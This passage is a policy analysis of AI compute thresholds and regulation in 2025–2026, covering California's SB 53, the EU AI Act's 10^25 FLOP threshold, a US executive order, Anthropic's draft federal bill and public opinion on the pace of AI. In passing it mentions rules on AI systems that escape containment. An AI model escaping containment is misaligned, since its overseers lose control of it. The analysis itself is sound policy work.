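| In force | Never | January 2026 | January 2027 |

Both states replaced a test of what the model cost with a test of what the company earns. This spares small companies more reliably, because a cheap training run can't bring them under the heavier duties. But a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and no product yet could train a model with far more than 10^26 operations and, in California, would owe only the lighter duties, such as a short report on the model and notice of serious incidents.

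SB 53 also made its threshold harder to update. Under SB 1047, a state agency would have set a new compute figure every year. Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology only recommends changes to the definitions, and the legislature must pass another law to make them. The department must consider whether developers could tell in advance that a new definition would cover them and whether outsiders could verify it. Its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 already fall below the threshold, so SB 53 doesn't treat them as frontier models, regardless of their capabilities.

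Haste can't explain any of this, because Wiener had a year between the two bills. During that year, a group of experts that Newsom had convened published a report on frontier AI policy that discussed compute thresholds at length. California still kept the fixed number and weakened the requirements it triggered.

### The European threshold

The European Commission has had the clearest opportunity to change course, because it can amend the 10^25 threshold without a new law and must do so when necessary. It began by adding detail, in 2025 guidelines that cover companies that modify somebody else's model. According to Pinsent Masons's description of the Commission's first outline of the rule, a company that modifies a model with systemic risk takes on a provider's duties if it uses more than a third of 10^25 FLOP. At the prices Jack Clark used in March 2024, that much compute cost about $2.3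 million. The AI Office assumed that no existing modification was large enough to trigger the rule.

By July 2025, France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and a prominent voice on AI risk, also supported a revision and a rebuttal mechanism. The Commission promised to brief the member states in September and preferred to keep the threshold separate from its wider effort to simplify EU digital law.

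In October 2025, the Commission's Joint Research Centre published a study it had commissioned, *Training Compute Thresholds: Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*. In it, Erben, Negele and colleagues proposed a framework for adjusting the threshold, with regular reviews and continuing assessment by regulators and expert groups. They also suggested requiring companies to notify the Commission when they commit resources to a training run, before the run begins.

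A revision still seemed likely the following February, when Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026), a law firm newsletter, reported that a Commission planning document tentatively scheduled a delegated act on the threshold for 2026. But in April, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had not committed to a revision. He expected tens of models to pass 10^25 in the coming months.

In July, the EU amended the AI Act itself through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which postponed the rules for high-risk systems, banned systems that make non-consensual intimate images, and reduced paperwork for smaller companies. It did not change the threshold, and the European Commission was still displaying a text that contained the 10^25 figure in late November. Even if the Commission adopted a delegated act to change it in December 2026, Parliament and the Council would normally have three months to object,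 so the threshold would be unlikely to change before March 2027.

The Commission has not explained the delay. One difficulty is that a tenfold increase in the threshold would have ended the presumption of systemic risk for 31 of the 33 models on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, including every European one, and later for most of Anthropic's 2026 models. The Commission could still have designated such models one by one, using criteria other than compute, but its planning document also postponed further work on those criteria.

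Raising the threshold would exempt the companies that France and Germany want to help, but it would also exempt models that the law was written to cover. Leaving it unchanged puts little burden on the Commission for now, because companies do the extra work. But the Commission can't justify waiting by citing a lack of evidence, because its own research centre has published a method for updating the threshold.

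The Commission is still interested in dangerous AI. By November 2026, it had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The EU has also backed a proposal by Finland and Norway, signed by 20 other countries, for an international body to monitor AI safety. Uuk reports in an earlier issue that the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, pledged to keep seeking an international agreement on AI security despite American resistance. European officials who worry about advanced AI have asked for monitoring, and the governments that want to change the compute rule want it to cover fewer companies. Neither group is known to have proposed limiting how fast training runs grow.

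### Voluntary measures in Washington

In June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which is narrower than the Biden order he had revoked. The new order asks developers to give the government up to 30 days to examine a new model before they release it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Participation is voluntary, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the order does not require developers to get a license or clearance.

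The order told agencies to define a "covered frontier model" by its cyber capabilities rather than its compute, and to develop a classified benchmarking process by 1 August 2026. Google had asked the EU for something similar in 2023, when tests of dangerous capabilities were too immature to write into law. A capability test can catch a small, efficiently trained model that a compute threshold would miss. However, it works only on a model that already exists, and a developer can't check before training whether its model will be covered under a secret benchmark.

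The Congressional Research Service warns that the review could have gaps if major developers decline to take part, the government defines covered models narrowly, or 30 days is too short to find the risks. It also mentions that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. The government was therefore willing to intervene against a particular model that alarmed it, even though it declined to require reviews in advance.

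The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed with Trump in September 2026, is also a set of voluntary commitments.

Congress has considered binding rules. A discussion draft of a Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would set up transparency and assessment frameworks and security testing for frontier models. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026, and it appears to have grown out of that draft. According to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), the FRONTIER Act would require outside evaluators to assess developers' models and practices for catastrophic risk, and would set standards and licensing requirements for those evaluators. It would also override state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois.

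Licensing evaluators is very different from licensing training runs. The bill's supporters want competent outsiders to examine what companies build, so the law would again regulate safety work rather than size.

### The dispute over 10^25

In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to members of Congress. The bill would treat models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier models, a tenth of the threshold used by California and New York. Some critics called the bill too broad, and others called it too weak.

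David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI czar, thought the bill too broad. In a 17 October post titled "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?", he wrote that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage start-ups. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces part of the post. On 30 November, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he put leading models at about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold, and argued that large companies could absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones.

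Sacks was right about cost. If chips kept getting cheaper at their usual rate, the chip time for a run of 10^25 FLOP cost about $3 million by October 2026, which many start-ups can afford. If an outside evaluation cost $1 million, it would add a third to the chip cost of a run at the threshold, but only about 0.3 percent for a run of 10^27 FLOP.

His claim about frontier models was weaker. The largest known run used about 50 times the threshold, but by figures Anthropic disclosed four days after his November remarks, most of its 2026 models exceeded the threshold by less than a factor of ten, if at all. If Congress had raised the threshold to 10^26 to satisfy Sacks, it would have exempted several of the strongest models on the market.

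Better algorithms also make 10^25 a less drastic figure than it looks. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a model trained with 10^25 operations in October 2026 is about as capable as one trained with 10^26 in the summer of 2025. At that rate, a threshold in October 2026 would have to be about 2 × 10^24 to cover models as capable as a 10^26 model was in August 2024, when California's legislature passed SB 1047. If efficiency improves threefold a year, the threshold would have to be about 9 × 10^24, close to the number Anthropic chose.

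Anthropic could have made this argument, and it knew in October how little compute its own models had taken. In the company's public reply, Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, said that the part of the bill overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and that Anthropic would revise it. He also suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints, Hashim reports. Neither statement answered Sacks's objection. A revenue test like those of California and New York would meet much of it without exempting efficient models from large companies.

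Cimino was mainly answering safety advocates, who cared less about the threshold than about how the draft would treat models above it. The Commerce Department could stop a dangerous model only by persuading a federal court, which would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to outside evaluators. The court would have to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the court would not have to weigh the harm of allowing the model.

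Politico, as relayed by 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic pitches Congress on when Washington could block a frontier AI model* (2026), also reports that the government could block a model only if it risked more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. SB 53 uses the same figures to define a catastrophic risk, but they determine what a company must assess and report, not when a government may act.

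The draft would let outside evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, and never let the Commerce Department set standards for a safe model. Hashim still found it better than the FRONTIER Act in some respects, including its rules on company security and on AI systems that escape containment or automate AI research.

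The draft therefore combined the broadest compute threshold of any recent American proposal with unusually narrow powers to stop a model. Anthropic had publicly called for the industry to slow down, but its bill would have made it harder for a government to slow a particular company. A growth limit would make this easier, because it would stop a training run without a court having to decide whether the run was dangerous.

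### Public opinion and the employees' letter

In a poll of 2,140 American adults taken from 24 to 28 September 2026, 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast in the United States and 8 percent too slowly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, Associated Press, 2026) reports that another 27 percent answered "about right". *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) gives a margin of error of 2.9 points. It also reports that 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans chose "too fast", so most Republicans disagreed with a Republican president who opposed slowing down.

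Americans had similar worries in 2023. In May, a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,415 adults found that 61 percent thought AI could threaten civilisation. In July, YouGov polled 1,001 voters on behalf of the AI Policy Institute, a group that campaigns for regulation. Seventy-two percent preferred to slow AI development down and 8 percent preferred to speed it up.

These figures don't show that opinion cooled between 2023 and 2026. The 2023 question was about what voters wanted to happen, while the 2026 one was about how all adults judged the present pace, and an advocacy group's choice of questions can raise the measured support for its cause. The polls do rule out the explanation that governments passed over growth limits in 2023 because the public wanted AI to develop faster.

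Pressure also came from employees of AI companies, which a slowdown would affect. In July 2026, more than 1,100 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The letter did not propose any particular limit.

When Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September, he also asked for outside evaluators and an antitrust waiver so that competitors could coordinate on safety (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*). Sacks replied that the companies should slow down by themselves and ask for nothing in return. He wanted developers to be held in check by product liability rather than government approval (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He told an interviewer that the fears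 were "becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

Companies said they wanted coordination because a company that slows down alone can lose its customers to rivals, and his advice ignores this. Liability works better for harms that a court can trace to one product than for a race in which every company's speed depends on the others'.

### Why the demand has not produced a growth limit

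A person who tells a pollster that AI is moving too fast may want fewer layoffs, safer chatbots, no data center nearby or a ban on superintelligence. None of these polls asked about limits on training compute. In the AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 adults thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. A politician can respond to both concerns without limiting the size of training runs.

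Many voters also want innovation and economic growth, which a limit on compute growth might reduce. About half of adults thought it highly important for the government to promote technological innovation, and most said the same of growing the economy. Support for slowing down in general could shrink once opponents described a specific law and its drawbacks.

Neither party has much to gain yet from promising to restrain AI. Labow reports that when the poll asked which party would handle AI better, 23 percent of adults chose the Democrats, 21 percent the Republicans and 39 percent neither. A party that could win votes by promising restraint would have a reason to settle on a measure and pass a bill. With opinion this evenly divided, a candidate who backed a growth limit would oppose the industry without knowing whether doing so would win votes.

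A federal limit would also need either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house of Congress. Trump has rejected a slowdown because he thinks China would gain an advantage, and he has called the existential risks of AI a "hoax". Legislators who know a bill will probably fail tend to write it as a statement of principle. That may be one reason the boldest bill of the year, by Sanders and Casar, proposed a ban on superintelligence instead of a modest yearly ceiling.

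The people most likely to draft a growth limit had also turned to other ideas, such as limits on research, waiting periods and tests. A 2023 proposal to limit compute growth had little organised support. Support for slowing down was much greater in 2026, but few of the people organising it wanted to limit the growth of training runs.

### How the explanations fared

Governments mostly didn't use better information when it arrived, which suggests that lack of information wasn't the main obstacle. California repeated the 10^26 threshold five months after Kumar and Manning published their forecast, and the Commission left 10^25 in place after receiving the study it had commissioned. SB 53 doesn't require developers to publish how much compute a new model took, which a government would need to know before limiting compute.

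The explanation still partly holds, because the public compute figures were poor. Until December 2026, outside researchers had typically overestimated the compute behind Claude models, so a ceiling based on their estimates might have been too high to restrict Anthropic. The AI Act requires providers to record their training compute and give the figure to the AI Office on request, so poor public figures are a weaker excuse for the EU than for the US federal government or California.

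If industry pressure explains the choice, later laws should have weaker duties and narrower coverage, and both predictions held up well. SB 53 and the RAISE Act were milder than the bills that preceded them, and France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to help their companies. But the Commission has not raised the threshold, as it would have by now if companies simply got what they wanted. Companies also wanted different things. Anthropic proposed a low threshold, while Sacks opposed it on behalf of start-ups. Anthropic's draft, the amended RAISE Act and SB 53 all give governments little power to stop a model in advance. If the industry has a common interest, it is probably in avoiding that power, and a limit on compute growth would be a strong form of it.

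Fear of falling behind has the best direct evidence, because the president has given it as his reason. It explains the federal refusal to slow down in 2026 better than anything else. It explains less about Europe, where governments worry about catching up with American companies and could have gained from a ceiling that held the leaders back. It also seems to matter more to officials than to voters, since slightly fewer than half of adults in the AP-NORC poll thought competing with China was highly important. It can't be assumed to explain the American threshold, which a different administration chose in 2023, though Senator Blumenthal was already making the same argument then.

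If legal limits had been decisive, legislatures should have gone further than presidents, because they can create new powers. California and New York went further than Trump's voluntary order, but only as far as disclosure. Both had stricter provisions in earlier bills and dropped them for political reasons, not because a court had struck them down. The order to Anthropic to suspend access to a model also suggests that a president who wants to restrict AI can sometimes do so, though suspending one model is much easier to justify than limiting an industry's growth. Legal limits on states may matter more in future, because the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would both override state laws on frontier AI and would probably prevent a state from adopting its own growth limit.

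If poor measurability explains the choice, governments should have abandoned compute as it became less reliable. Executive Order 14409 did replace it with tests of cyber capabilities, but the two states kept compute and added a revenue criterion, and Anthropic's draft kept it with a lower threshold. Lawmakers evidently still find compute useful for deciding which developers should publish a safety plan or hire an evaluator. A growth limit would use it to decide who may train a model at all. Governments also declined to use it that way in 2023, when confidence in it for that purpose was higher.
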